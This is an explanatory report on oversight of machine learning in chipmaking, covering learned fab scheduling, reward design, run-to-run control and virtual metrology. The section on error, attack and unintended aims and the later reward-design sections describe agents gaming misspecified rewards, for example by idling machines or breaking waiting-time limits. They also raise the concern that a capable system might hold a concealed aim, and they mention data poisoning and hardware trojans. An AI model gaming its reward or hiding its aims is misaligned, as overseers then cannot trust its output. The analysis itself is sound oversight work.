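# Oversight of Machine Learning in Chip Design, Manufacturing and Supply

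## How chips are made and where machine learning enters

A computer chip is a set of electronic circuits that a factory builds up in layers on a slice of silicon called a wafer. Going from first idea to delivered product usually takes a year and a half or more, and software makes many small decisions along the way. It picks which batch of wafers a machine will process next, adjusts how long an etching step runs, finds a position for each block of circuitry, and works out how many chips to start this week for a customer who will want them in six months. Some of this software learns from data. Engineers have recently begun using language models too, to help write and check the circuits that later language models will run on.

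The use of machine learning in chipmaking raises ordinary questions of engineering oversight about what these systems decide on their own, who checks them, and how good the evidence is that they work. It also raises the more unusual question of whether AI systems that influence the supply of AI hardware pose a risk that somebody should monitor. Answering these questions requires some understanding of how companies make chips, because the effect of a mistake depends on where in the process it happens. For example, a program that chooses which batch to process next can delay a delivery, while one that writes circuit code can put the same mistake into a million chips.

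### Five kinds of method

Companies use the term "AI" loosely, and the software in chip production works in at least five different ways.

The simplest is a fixed rule, an instruction that an engineer wrote down and that never changes by itself: take the lot with the earliest due date. (A lot is a batch of wafers, usually up to 25, that travels through the chip factory, or fab, together.)

Mathematical optimisation computes a good plan from explicit equations and constraints, without learning from data. Scheduling often uses mixed-integer programming, where some of the unknowns are yes-or-no choices. Let x(i, m, t) equal 1 if lot i starts on machine m at time t, and 0 otherwise. A solver looks for the values of x that minimise the sum of w(i) × L(i) over all lots, where L(i) is how late lot i finishes and w(i) is how much that lateness matters. Every lot must start exactly once, and no machine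 can process two lots at the same time. A real fab has many more constraints, but anyone with access to them can still check whether a schedule meets them.

Supervised learning fits a model to past cases with known answers, then uses it to predict the answer for a new case. Virtual metrology, for example, fits a model to data from wafers that the fab has both processed and measured. The model then predicts a new wafer's measurements from the machine's sensor data, so the fab does not have to measure that wafer.

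Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. An untrained system would not be allowed to practise on a working fab, so it trains in a simulator. *Using ML For Improved Fab Scheduling*, a survey of the field in the trade magazine Semiconductor Engineering, describes agents that begin with random proposals and improve as they receive rewards and penalties. The quality of the simulator and the reward limits how good the result can be.

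A language-model agent is a language model that carries out multi-step work by calling software tools. It might write circuit code, run a simulation, read the error report and try again.

Much of the "AI" in fabs is mathematical optimisation. For example, the London company Flexciton sells scheduling software, and its entry in a trade association's directory, SEMI's *Flexciton* (2019), advertises "A.I. and optimisation", but the technology it describes is mixed-integer optimisation. Seagate's fab in Derry, Northern Ireland, adopted the software after years of using hard-coded rules, its own optimisation algorithms and simulations, according to Fortune's *This startup could help ease the semiconductor shortage* (2021). The production planner that Steele, Elaoud and colleagues built for Seagate also computes all of its targets by mathematical optimisation. A solver has no training data to corrupt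 and does not learn from experience, so a concern about learned systems may not apply to it. Readers therefore learn very little from an announcement that a fab "uses AI" unless they know the method.

### From specification to tape-out

OpenAI's Jalapeño is a convenient example of an AI accelerator, a chip specialised for AI work, because its dates are unusually well known. OpenAI (2026) announced it in June 2026 as a chip for inference, which means running language models that are already trained. OpenAI designed the architecture. Broadcom, a chip company, turned it into a physical design and supplied networking, and Celestica, a hardware manufacturer, worked on the boards and racks. This division of labour is common. For example, Broadcom has long done similar work on Google's accelerators.

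Chip design begins with a specification of what the chip must do, how fast and on how much power. Engineers then describe the circuit in code at register-transfer level (RTL), which states what values the circuit stores and how they change from one clock tick to the next. They write some blocks themselves and license others ready-made. Electronic design automation (EDA) software translates the RTL into logic gates, places the gates on the chip and routes the wires between them. Grunewald and Phenicie estimate in *How AI Chips Are Made* that designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, based partly on conversations with people in the industry. The stages overlap too much to be timed separately.

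OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when a company sends the finished design off for manufacture. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months, from the hiring of the team to November 2025. The figures are compatible because they have different starting points. OpenAI credits its own models with part of the speed. Its *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) lists exploring implementations, shortening verification loops and optimising arithmetic circuits among the jobs the company gave to AI. OpenAI does not explain in either of its announcements who reviewed the models' work, or how.

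Verification, the work of checking whether the circuit behaves as intended, takes roughly half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 engineers and managers. Teams simulate the design, scan the code for errors and formally prove some properties of some parts. They cannot simulate every state of a modern processor, so verification always relies partly on sampling.

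Sign-off is the final set of checks before tape-out. The fab supplies many of the rules for these checks. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, gives customers design kits and files for two standard checks. One tests whether the factory can manufacture the shapes in the layout, and the other tests whether the layout matches the circuit diagram. Sign-off also includes other checks, such as whether signals arrive on time. A design can pass all of them and still do the wrong thing, because the layout can match a circuit that is itself wrong.

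### Masks, wafers and packages

After tape-out, the design goes to a mask maker, which TSMC has in-house. A photomask works like a stencil. Light shines through it and prints one layer's pattern on the wafer. Making a set of masks usually takes weeks.

The fab then repeats a short cycle many times. One machine deposits a layer of material on the wafer, another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, a third exposes the chemical to light through a mask, and others etch away whatever the pattern leaves unprotected. Implanting, polishing, cleaning and measuring take place between these steps. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021), the American trade body, a wafer goes through 400 to 1,400 steps and spends an average of about 12 weeks in the fab, or 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Jalapeño is in the advanced group because TSMC makes its main die, the bare piece of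 silicon, on a 3-nanometre process. Engineers and technicians oversee the work and maintain the machines, but people rarely carry wafers by hand.

Scheduling a fab is hard because each lot keeps returning to the same kinds of machine, so today's choices change next week's queues. Machines also break down, furnaces wait for several lots to process together, and some coatings spoil if the lot doesn't reach a later step in time. Semiconductor Engineering's article concludes that no exact model of a full fab exists, which is why fabs rely on rules of thumb and on people. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (2025) names first-in-first-out and earliest-due-date as common rules for dispatching, which is choosing the waiting lot that a free machine processes next. Fabs typically reserve optimisation for the bottleneck machines, often those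 in lithography, the step that prints patterns with light.

Manufacturers test each finished wafer, cut it into dies, discard the bad ones and seal the good ones in packages. A fab's profit depends heavily on its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. An accelerator also needs stacks of fast memory beside the main die, and TSMC's technique for joining them takes time. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that, for Nvidia's accelerators, wafer testing and cutting take one to four weeks, and packaging, final assembly and final test then take about eight. Including fabrication, the estimated total is 23 to 32 weeks from the start of an advanced wafer to a finished accelerator. Yinug's *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage* gives a total of up to 26 weeks for chips in general, including six for packaging.

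Jalapeño fits this fairly well. By late August 2026 its engineers had had working silicon for about three months, so the first chips must have arrived around May, about six months after tape-out. OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production and planned to first deploy it by the end of the year. Shan and colleagues expected volume production to ramp up gradually over 2027.

| Stage | A decision that software makes | Usual method |
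|---|---|---|
| Specification | Which mix of computing, memory and networking does best on simulated workloads | Simulation and mathematical optimisation; people choose |
| RTL | What code implements a block, and which tests to run on it | People, with language-model agents drafting a growing part |
| Layout | Where each gate and wire goes | Mathematical optimisation; reinforcement learning in some tools |
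| Sign-off | Whether the layout passes | Fixed rules |
| Mask making | How to distort the mask so that the printed shape comes out right | Mathematical optimisation on a physical model |
| Fab, dispatching | Which lot goes next | Fixed rules; mathematical optimisation at bottlenecks; some reinforcement learning |
| Fab, process control | What settings a machine uses for its next run | Fixed formulas, sometimes fed by supervised learning |
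| Fab, inspection | Whether a mark on a wafer is a defect | Fixed thresholds and supervised learning |
| Test and packaging | Whether a die is good enough to package | Fixed limits |
| Delivery | How many wafers to start, and for whom | Supervised learning for forecasts, mathematical optimisation for the plan; people approve |

The process-control row covers run-to-run control, which adjusts a machine's settings between runs to keep its results on target. Large fabs mix these methods freely, and TSMC reports using machine learning in several of the fab rows. Still, learned systems are mostly used to predict or propose something, while decisions to pass a design or a die rely mostly on fixed rules.

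### Four questions about autonomy

Vendors of design software like to publish numbered levels of autonomy, but a single number hides too much. Four questions give a better description of any system in the table:

1. What does it set?
2. Who approves what it sets?
3. What limits bind it?
4. What happens when it fails?

The earliest-due-date rule at an etching machine sets the order in which waiting lots enter the machine. It does not change the recipe or the route. An engineer approved the rule once, perhaps years ago, and in an automated fab nobody approves the individual selections. The rule can select only from lots already waiting for that step, and other software may hold back a lot that would miss a time limit at a later step. A poor selection can make a lot late or, in a worse case, let a coating spoil, so that the fab has to redo or scrap some wafers. Staff see the queue growing and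 dispatch lots by hand until they have fixed the rule.

The rule therefore runs without human approval, and few people should worry about it. A language-model agent that edits RTL and needs an engineer to approve every change formally has less autonomy. But if the engineer skims 300 changes a day, the approval provides little protection, and a failure may go unnoticed until the chips come back from the fab. The answers therefore have to be considered together.

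Fabs also find shadow mode useful as an intermediate answer to the second question. In this mode, a system makes recommendations without acting on them, and staff compare its choices with what the fab actually did.

### Error, attack and unintended aims

Trouble with such a system can come from three sources, and they call for different checks.

The familiar problem is error, as when a model trained on last year's sensor readings misjudges a new machine, or an agent misreads a specification. Nobody intends an error or designs it to escape tests, so ordinary testing has a fair chance of finding it. In a fab, an error also tends to show up eventually in the yield.

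An attacker, by contrast, knows about the tests and works around them. The classic example is the hardware trojan, a malicious change hidden in a chip's design or manufacture, which may do nothing until a rare signal triggers it. An attacker can also corrupt the data a model learns from. Passing the standard tests is therefore weak evidence that no one has tampered with a chip or model, and controls on who can change designs, manufacturing processes and training data matter much more.

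The last source is a system that pursues an aim its owners did not intend. Semiconductor Engineering's article contains a harmless example. Suppose a fab rewards a dispatching system only for never breaking the time limit in a lithography sequence. Sending in one lot at a time would satisfy that aim almost perfectly but leave a very expensive machine idle for long stretches. The system would score well on its own measure, so the measure would not reveal the problem, though any supervisor would spot it within a shift. People worry about a more capable system whose training has left it with an aim that does not show in its everyday output, or that it has some reason to conceal.

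Integrity risk is the risk that someone or something alters a chip, or a decision about chips, without those responsible noticing. It comes mainly from attacks and unintended aims, but the causes can be hard to tell apart. When an attacker corrupts a model, the result looks to the fab like an unintended aim, and a trojan that somebody finds may be mistaken for an honest error.

### Why silicon is hard to repair

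Nobody can rewire a chip after it leaves the fab, whereas a software company can send out a correction overnight. The chip's owner can switch off the faulty part or work around it in software, though this often slows the chip. If that fails, the designers must revise the circuit, pay for at least some new masks and wait for new wafers. For an accelerator, that means repeating most of the 23 to 32 weeks. OpenAI built redundancy into Jalapeño's cores and memory channels so that a die with a few bad spots remains usable. This protects against random manufacturing defects but not against design flaws, which are present in every copy, including the spares.

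Companies often need these revisions. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a commentary on the survey of 604 participants, only 5% of those working on custom chips reported that their first silicon was a success, down from 14.4% in 2024. Most needed several attempts before production. The survey drew heavily on processor and accelerator projects, which are difficult, and Siemens does not name a cause for the fall. First silicon usually has flaws even though projects spend about half their time on verification. Testing on real chips catches much of what verification missed, and the designers then revise the chip. An attacker would aim for a flaw that both verification and testing miss, because those are the flaws that reach customers.

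## Results of learned scheduling in working fabs

A bad scheduling decision does not change the circuit design, so manufacturers can risk trying learned software in scheduling earlier than in most other areas. The American memory maker Micron lets such software run without a person approving each change. Public evidence on how well this works is limited. Nearly all of the large gains come from simulations, and the clearest gain in a working fab came from software that does not learn.

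### Choosing the next lot

A fab's schedule goes out of date almost immediately because lots return to the same machines many times and machines break down without warning. Computing the best schedule is also NP-hard, even in the textbook version where each lot visits each machine once, so no known method stays fast as the numbers of lots and machines grow. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs*, by a team led by the German chipmaker Infineon, notes that even if a solver could schedule a realistic fab in a few hours, the schedule would be too old to use within minutes.

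Limits on waiting time make this worse. For example, a fab may clean a lot in a chemical bath and then have to start it in a furnace within a set time, before the surface oxidises or picks up contamination. If the lot waits too long, the fab loses some of the chips, repeats earlier steps or scraps the wafers. Engineers at Applied Materials, an American company that sells chipmaking equipment and factory software, have worked on this problem for years. Yedidsion, Dawadi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Queue-Time Management in Semiconductor Manufacturing* that a lot should not enter the bath unless a furnace will be free in time. The key decision is therefore when to clean the lot, because the scheduling rule at the furnace can only affect which of the waiting lots are processed within the limit.

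A machine that has just become free needs its next lot quickly, and a popular way of choosing is to score every waiting lot and take the highest. The score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + …

Each f is a property of the lot, such as its urgency, and each w is how much that property matters at this machine.

Whoever sets the weights in a machine's scoring rule controls the order of work without picking individual lots. Suppose a machine scores lots on urgency and on setup match, which is how little the machine has to change before processing the lot. Lot A scores 0.9 on urgency and 0.2 on setup match, while lot B scores 0.4 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7 for urgency and 0.3 for setup match, A gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 and B gets 0.55, so the machine takes A. With the weights reversed, A gets 0.41 and B gets 0.75, so it takes B. If the two weights add up to 1, the choice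 flips when the weight on urgency drops below about 0.58.

Real rules use more properties than this. *Simulation Based Multi-Objective Fab Scheduling by Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2019) lists some typical ones. One is a waiting-time score that is high for a lot near its limit and falls to zero once the lot has passed it, presumably because the lot can no longer be saved.

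Engineers usually set the weights by hand. *Application of Simulation Based Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Lot Dispatching Rules* (2022), by Jung, Kim and colleagues at the Korean memory maker SK Hynix, explains why this is difficult. The properties come in different units, so part of each weight is a conversion factor. Managers also judge the fab on results such as total cycle time (how long lots take to get through the fab), and it is hard to predict how slightly more weight on setup match at one machine will affect cycle time weeks later.

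### Learned weights in live production

Micron's fabs use a weighted rule of this kind. Setting separate weights by hand for hundreds of machines was impractical, so Micron and minds.ai, a Californian software company, used reinforcement learning to set them. *Supporting Fab Operations Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sood, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024), a short conference paper, describes the system. The agents set the weights for each machine according to the work waiting there, and the ordinary dispatching rule then scores the lots and picks one. Engineers still define success by deciding, based on current demand, how much the reward should favour, for example, throughput over cycle time.

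The agents trained on nearly two months of scheduling data from real fabs, with the last two weeks held out for evaluation. The baseline was the weights that engineers had set by hand.

Micron released the agents in stages, using acceptance criteria it had set beforehand. At first they ran in shadow mode, suggesting changes and predicting the results. Manufacturing engineers then decided, shift by shift, whether to follow the advice. Eventually the agents ran autonomously.

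The agent whose results the paper reports was meant to get more wafers through the bottleneck machines. It was rewarded for using those machines more efficiently without increasing the number of lots that exceeded their waiting-time limits. Sood and colleagues conclude that wafer production rose with "virtually no downsides".

Sood and colleagues' evidence is a single chart of the percentage improvement in each shift. They give no average and do not say how many fabs or machines were involved, how long the agents ran autonomously, or how many lots broke a waiting-time limit before and after. The chart also can't show harm, because it uses zero both for shifts with no improvement and for shifts with negative effects, where the system went back to the engineers' default settings. The baseline is unclear too. A fab can run each shift only once, with either the agents' weights or the engineers',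 so the figure for the other option must come from a simulation or from different shifts, but they do not say which.

Seven of the nine authors worked for minds.ai and the other two for Micron, and nobody independent appears to have evaluated the system. The two companies had already presented the work at an industry conference in May 2024, according to the programme, SEMI's *Smart Manufacturing 2* (2024). In its profile for an industry group, ISES's *minds.ai, Inc*, minds.ai advertises 3% to 7% higher use of bottleneck machines, but it credits this to a different product, which predicts processing times and machine availability. It gives no figure for its reinforcement-learning scheduler, for which it promises "engineer oversight".

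The deployment is still important evidence that a large manufacturer was willing to let learned software adjust its dispatching, but it is weak evidence of how much Micron gained. Because the chart has a floor at zero, I think it would look favourable even if the agents did little on average.

### Keeping trained agents up to date

A scheduling agent may perform worse after a fab buys machines or changes its products. SK Hynix ran into this problem with an approach much like Micron's. Jung and colleagues trained an agent in a simulation of one of the company's fabs, partly because some incidents are too rare in a real fab to learn from. They had to retrain it whenever the simulation data changed, such as when a new machine arrived. In most cases the agent chose weights much as an engineer would. For example, when the target was total wafer moves (the number of wafers that complete a step),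 it put a heavy weight on avoiding setup changes. But it occasionally put heavy weights on properties that seemed unrelated to the target, and the team found it very difficult to work out why.

The odd weights are a problem for any fab that relies on human approval, because an engineer who sees a strange recommendation has to decide whether the agent has found something useful or made a mistake. The weights themselves don't help much with that decision. The engineer can also check the predicted results, but those come from the same system.

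According to Sood and colleagues, an automated process at Micron triggers retraining, evaluates the agents and rolls out new versions in every fab that uses them, without adding to the manufacturing engineers' work. They present this as an advantage, and for a busy engineer it is one, but the agent now running may not be the one that engineers spent weeks checking. Sood and colleagues do not say whether a retrained version goes back through shadow mode.

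*Productization of Reinforcement Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Yedidsion, Norman and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail a similar system, which Applied Materials had to build around its agents to sell them as part of its SmartFactory software. The system collects past and current data from the fab and trains agents in a simulator. During training, it periodically saves a copy of the agent, tests the copies on scenarios not used in training, and keeps the best one. It also detects when conditions in the fab drift away from the training data, and retrains if necessary. Operators who know nothing about machine learning can train and evaluate an agent through a graphical interface, and the fab can change the weights in the reward when its priorities change.

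The company also says its product includes fail-safes to prevent catastrophic failures, but it doesn't explain what triggers them or what they do. The paper names no customer and gives no production figures, so it doesn't show whether the product works. It is useful as a list of what an equipment supplier thinks a learned scheduler needs.

### Larger gains in simulation

The most ambitious recent study, *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues, 2026), comes from the Politecnico di Milano, an Italian university, and the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics. Micron's agents adjust the weights of an existing rule, but these researchers replaced the rule with one central agent, which chose the next lot for each machine in a simulated fab whenever that machine became free.

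The reward has two parts. The first scores each decision as it happens:

decision reward = −(a × processing time + b × idle time + c × corrosion time)

Here idle time is how long the machine stands empty before the lot starts, corrosion time is how long the choice breaks a corrosion limit, and a, b and c are weights. The second part arrives later and covers the whole fab. It rises when completed wafer moves increase over a recent window and when the machines are busier on average. Researchers need both parts because a single decision hardly affects the fab's output, and any effect it has is mixed with those of thousands of other decisions.

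A filter enforces the technological constraints on the agent's choices before the simulated fab carries them out. If π is the agent's preference among the waiting lots in state s, the fab carries out C(π, s), where C is the filter. C blocks a forbidden lot no matter how strong the agent's preference for it is.

The filter is more important than it appears from the formula, because the reward used in the second phase of training has no corrosion term. In the first phase, the agents learned from about 7 million simulated decisions made by a random policy, and only the decision reward counted. In the second, they trained in the simulator for 50 shifts, and only the fab-wide reward counted. An agent might still avoid some corrosion risk because of its earlier training, but the second phase did not reward this, and the filter was needed to limit the risk.

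The best agent raised throughput by 20.7% compared with first-in-first-out, averaged over ten test scenarios with three random starts each. However, first-in-first-out is a weak baseline. The simple rule of always taking the lot with the shortest processing time raised throughput by 13.9%, so the agent's advantage over that rule is about 6%. Yeganeh and colleagues do not compare the agent with the rules that STMicroelectronics uses, which would have been the most informative test.

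The study used about one month of production data, and its reward did not include due dates. That could matter because a system that gains by running short jobs may leave long ones waiting, and a count of wafer moves would not reveal the delay. The best agent shifted work along the route, with one of seven segments holding 91% more lots than under first-in-first-out. Those lots may all have finished on time, but the reported measures, throughput and two kinds of machine utilisation, don't show whether they did.

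Infineon's results suggest that the measured gains from learned scheduling depend heavily on what it is compared with. On public test models, its researchers improved tardiness (how late lots finish) by double-digit percentages and throughput by single-digit ones. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* reports that the gains on a dataset from a real fab were no more than 4% in tardiness and 1% in throughput. The real fab had far more products, and many operations could run on only some of the machines in a group. It also had dispatching rules that experts had tuned for each group of machines, and these were the hardest to beat. A fab that already has good rules should probably expect gains closer to those in Infineon's real-fab test than to 20%, though even 1% more output is valuable in a factory that costs billions.

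### Optimisation in production

Seagate has published a clearer production result from its fab in Northern Ireland, which makes recording heads for hard drives using much the same methods as a chip fab. Moss, Xenos and O'Donnell (2022) report in *Deployment of an Advanced A.I. Scheduler at Photolithography* that the fab's Flexciton scheduler had been running around the clock for more than a year.

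Lithography is hard to schedule because each job needs a free machine and the right reticle (photomask) at the same time. Reticles are fragile, so the fab prefers to move them as little as possible, but keeping them still can leave machines idle. Every five minutes, the scheduler reads the positions of wafers and reticles, solves for both together and sends the result to the dispatching system. Despite the paper's title, the method is mathematical optimisation, with some rules of thumb to keep the computation manageable. The scheduler avoids stale schedules by covering only the lithography area.

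Moss and colleagues report 9.4% more lot moves, 4.3% less time in the queue and 5.3% fewer reticle moves. The 9.4% applies to one of four groups of lithography machines, the group whose reticles are kept in cabinets and fetched by hand by operators on the scheduler's instructions. They compared several months before the deployment with several months after it, but do not say whether the product mix or staffing changed in between. Two of the three authors worked for Flexciton. The 9.4% figure is weaker for these reasons, but Moss and colleagues do specify what increased and on which machines.

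In a second deployment, at a Florida fab of the Japanese chipmaker Renesas, Flexciton's scheduler groups lots into batches for cleaning and for the furnaces. *Deploying an Advanced A.I. Diffusion Scheduler at a Renesas Fab* (Adamson, Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) compares September 2022 with June 2023, when the fab had a similar amount of work. The average batch grew by 36% in cleaning and 13% at the furnaces. The paper also openly reports that lots took slightly longer to get through, because fuller batches mean more waiting. Renesas accepted this trade-off because it wanted fuller batches at the time.

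Lendermann (2024), in *About AI-Based Real-Time Dispatching as Compared to Optimized Scheduling in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, argues that results like Micron's prove less than they seem to. Researchers have shown that learned dispatching beats hand-written rules, which is unsurprising because it considers more factors, but not that it beats an optimised schedule. A dispatcher makes one local choice after another, while a scheduler can plan several steps together and include waiting-time limits directly. Training may also fail to cover the fab's current situation. Lendermann works for D-SIMLAB, a Singapore firm that sells scheduling and simulation tools, and offers no head-to-head test either. The argument about planning ahead seems right to me for areas with tight waiting-time limits. Only a test could show whether that advantage outweighs the speed of a trained agent when machines keep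 breaking down, and nobody seems to have published a comparison in the same fab.

A fab could run a much better test than any of these. Micron can already switch between the agents' weights and the default ones, so it could choose at random which to use in each period and compare the results. The periods would have to be fairly long, perhaps weeks, because today's dispatching changes later queues, and a shift may do well only by finishing work that the next shift would have done. Micron's shift-by-shift chart does not rule this out.

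### Who approves and what happens on failure

The four systems differ more in their oversight than in their algorithms.

| System | What does it set? | Who approves? | What limits bind it? | What happens when it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron's agents | Weights in the dispatching rule for each machine | Engineers, shift by shift at first; later nobody approves individual changes | The existing rule still picks the lot | Return to the engineers' default weights |
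| Applied Materials' product | A plan for releasing lots, which goes to the dispatching system | Operators train and evaluate the agent; the company does not say who approves each plan | Fail-safes that the company does not describe | Retraining if conditions drift; otherwise unclear |
| STMicroelectronics study | The next lot for every free machine | Nobody, since the fab is simulated | A hard filter on forbidden choices | No real wafers are at risk |
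| Seagate's scheduler | Batches, reticles and machines in lithography | Staff agreed the objectives; schedules then go out automatically | Constraints in the equations | A new schedule follows within five minutes; the authors describe no other fallback |

Seagate's scheduler and Micron's agents both run without anyone approving individual decisions, but Seagate's scheduler is easier to check because an engineer can test its schedules against the written constraints. Micron's engineers can see the weights the agents set and the results, but they can't readily see why the neural network produced those weights. However, Micron's design gives its agents less control. A bad set of weights can put lots in a poor order, but it can't send a lot to a machine that the ordinary rule would not allow.

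### When the reward ignores waiting time

Applied Materials' experiments show why rewarding throughput alone would be a mistake. In 2022, Yedidsion and colleagues simulated one cleaning bath and two furnaces, with a limit of 200 minutes between the two steps. A policy that released a lot at every opportunity finished ten lots in 31.3 time steps on average, faster than any other policy, but caused 29.9 violations of the limit. The trained agent took 32.1 time steps and caused no violations beyond those already unavoidable at the start.

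The following year the team moved to data from a real fab, with 74 machines and hundreds of types of part. Yedidsion, Dawadi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Deep Reinforcement Learning for Queue-Time Management in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, report these averages over 30 simulated days:

| Policy | Lots completed | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 122.83 | 12.63 |
| Fixed queue length | 120.60 | 1.63 |
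| Reinforcement learning | 119.47 | 1.30 |

Yedidsion and colleagues do not publish the numbers in their reward, although these determine which of the three policies scores best. Suppose a fab gives one point for each completed lot and deducts p points for each violation. If p is below about 0.2, releasing everything scores best, so an agent trained on that reward would learn to break the limits, and its training curve would look excellent. Between about 0.2 and 3.4, the best policy is the fixed queue, a simple rule that fabs have used for decades. Reinforcement learning scores best only if p is above about 3.4. That penalty seems high to me, since the worst ordinary outcome of a violation is one scrapped lot and some wasted machine time. The gap between reinforcement learning and the fixed queue is also small enough to be noise.

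*Dispatching in Real Front-End Fabs with Industrial Grade Discrete-Event Simulations* (Stöckermann, 2023) describes a simulation at Infineon in which an agent was first rewarded only for reducing the flow factor, the ratio of a lot's total time in the fab to its processing time. The flow factor improved, but total tardiness sometimes rose. Because Stöckermann also measured tardiness, the fix was simple. The reward was cut whenever tardiness was worse than under the existing rules. In the scenarios tested, this solved the problem and tardiness fell by between 18% and 37%, though the number of completed wafers rose by less than 1%.

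Choosing the numbers in a reward is often guesswork. Lee and colleagues gave their agent 1,000 points for each finished product and deducted 100 for each day a product was late and 500 for each setup change at a lithography machine. They say these values were arbitrary. Under them, one setup change counts as much as five products each finishing a day late, which a customer might dispute.

One way to avoid such trade-offs is to make the penalty larger than any gain that could offset it. *Yield Improvement Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dispatch Rule Tuning* (Norman, Dawadi and Yedidsion, 2024) used this approach in a simulation where lots could wait for a machine with better yield. In every period of 32 time steps, the agent could earn at most 32 points for using the better machines, and it lost 2,000 if fewer than 95% of lots finished on time. Its best strategy was therefore to meet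 the delivery target first and then improve yield. But if the fab falls so far behind that it will miss the target anyway, the penalty is the same however late the lots are, so the agent has no incentive to limit the delays.

A limit outside the agent, such as the filter in the STMicroelectronics study, is safer because it does not depend on anybody getting the reward right. But a filter at the furnace acts too late to limit waiting times, so the fab needs a gate that holds lots back before the cleaning step until there is room. Applied Materials put its agent in charge of that gate. A more cautious fab could let the agent propose releases but keep a fixed cap on the queue that the agent cannot raise.

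Micron's arrangement depends on the reward and on the return to default settings, but Sood and colleagues do not say which measurements trigger that return. If the trigger is a drop in throughput, the fab will not switch back when an agent raises throughput by letting lots wait too long. The fab should therefore count waiting-time violations separately and switch back when they rise as well.

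## Results of learned process control and inspection

Process control, unlike scheduling, changes what a machine does to a wafer. It sets how long a film grows or how much light a pattern receives, so a small error repeats on every wafer until somebody notices. Fabs have automated these adjustments for decades using simple formulas. Machine learning has mostly changed the formulas' inputs, replacing measurements with predictions. SK Hynix reports the clearest gains from this in production, though its figures are hard to interpret. A small, consistent bias in the predictions can go unnoticed for weeks.

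### Measuring, predicting and inspecting

A fab would ideally measure every wafer after every important step, but measuring machines are expensive, take up floor space and slow production. Kim argues in *From Lab to Fab* that fabs therefore often measure too few wafers. Kim runs Gauss Labs, which sells software to make up for the missing measurements, but academic researchers describe the same problem. In *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers*, Ai, Wong and Jang (2015) call measurements slow and infrequent and note that operators sometimes skip them.

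Virtual metrology estimates unmeasured values, such as film thickness, from a machine's sensor readings, including temperature, pressure and gas flow. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) lists polishing, plasma etching and chemical vapour deposition (growing a film from gases) as the steps where the method is well developed, because they produce plenty of data.

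Fault detection uses the same sensors for the simpler purpose of telling whether the machine behaved normally. The traditional method gives each sensor an upper and a lower limit, which produces many false alarms when there are many sensors. If a machine has 100 independent sensors, and each sensor's reading falls outside its limits by chance on 0.27% of wafers (the usual rate for limits set at three standard deviations), about 24% of wafers will trigger at least one false alarm. A learned model can reduce false alarms by combining all the readings into one score.

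In defect classification, an inspection machine flags marks on the wafer, and a classifier sorts images of them into types, such as scratches, particles and harmless discolouration. A high accuracy figure can mislead if most marks are harmless. If 50 marks out of 1,000 are real defects and the classifier is right about 95% of each kind, it finds about 48 of the defects but also raises about 48 false alarms. Unless engineers improve the model, they can reduce false alarms only by missing more defects. They also have to consider deliberate deception, since researchers have attacked models that inspect chip layouts.

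These systems can stop a machine or hold back a lot for review. Run-to-run control goes further and changes the machine's settings.

### From a prediction to a machine setting

Semiconductor Digest's *Factory-wide run-to-run process control* distinguishes feedback, which adjusts a machine based on its own results, from feed-forward, which adjusts a step to compensate for variation from an earlier step. For example, a fab using feed-forward etches longer when a film arrives too thick.

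The standard feedback controller assumes that the result is a straight-line function of one setting:

y = a + bu

Here y is the result, u is the setting, and b is how much the result changes when the setting rises by one unit. The offset a covers everything else, including wear and dirt in the machine. Engineers fix b in advance, and the controller keeps re-estimating a. After run k it calculates

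a_k = λ(y_k − b·u_k) + (1 − λ)a_(k−1)

The expression in the first bracket is the offset that the latest run implies. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the latest run gets against all earlier ones. For a target T, the next setting is

u = (T − a_k)/b

Suppose a machine grows 2 nm of film per second and the target is 100 nm. With an offset of zero, the controller sets 50 seconds. The machine then changes, and the next wafer comes out at 104 nm. With λ at 0.3, the new offset estimate is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the controller sets (100 − 1.2)/2 = 49.4 seconds. The next two films are 102.8 nm and 101.96 nm thick. Each run removes 30% of the remaining error. A higher λ would remove the error faster, but the controller would also react more to random noise.

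The same formula works in lithography. Onto Innovation's *Practical Approaches to Photolithography R2R* (2017) models the width of a printed line as a slope times the dose of light, plus an offset that the controller updates.

A fab could replace the straight line with a learned model, but a controller has to use the model backwards, working out the settings from the desired thickness. Ortega, Holzer and colleagues, in *Learnings from Multiple Implementations of Closed Loop AI/ML Controllers for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, warn that a complex model may give several possible settings, or unusable ones. They cite a case in which a linear model controlled a simple process better than a deep-learning model did. It is easier to keep the formula and feed it a predicted y.

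The main advantage of a predicted y is that it is available immediately. Ai and colleagues analysed how late measurements affect the controller. Let r be the true value of b divided by the value the controller uses. For λ = 0.3, their equations imply that the controller settles as long as r is below about 6.7 if it gets each result before the next run. The limit falls to about 4.3 if results arrive one run late, and to about 3.4 if they arrive two runs late. Above the limit, each correction overshoots by more than the last.

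### How a biased prediction stays hidden

The controller has no independent check on y. Suppose virtual metrology reads 2 nm too high in the deposition example. When the film is 100 nm thick, the prediction is 102 nm, so the controller shortens the deposition until the prediction is 100 nm and the true thickness is 98 nm.

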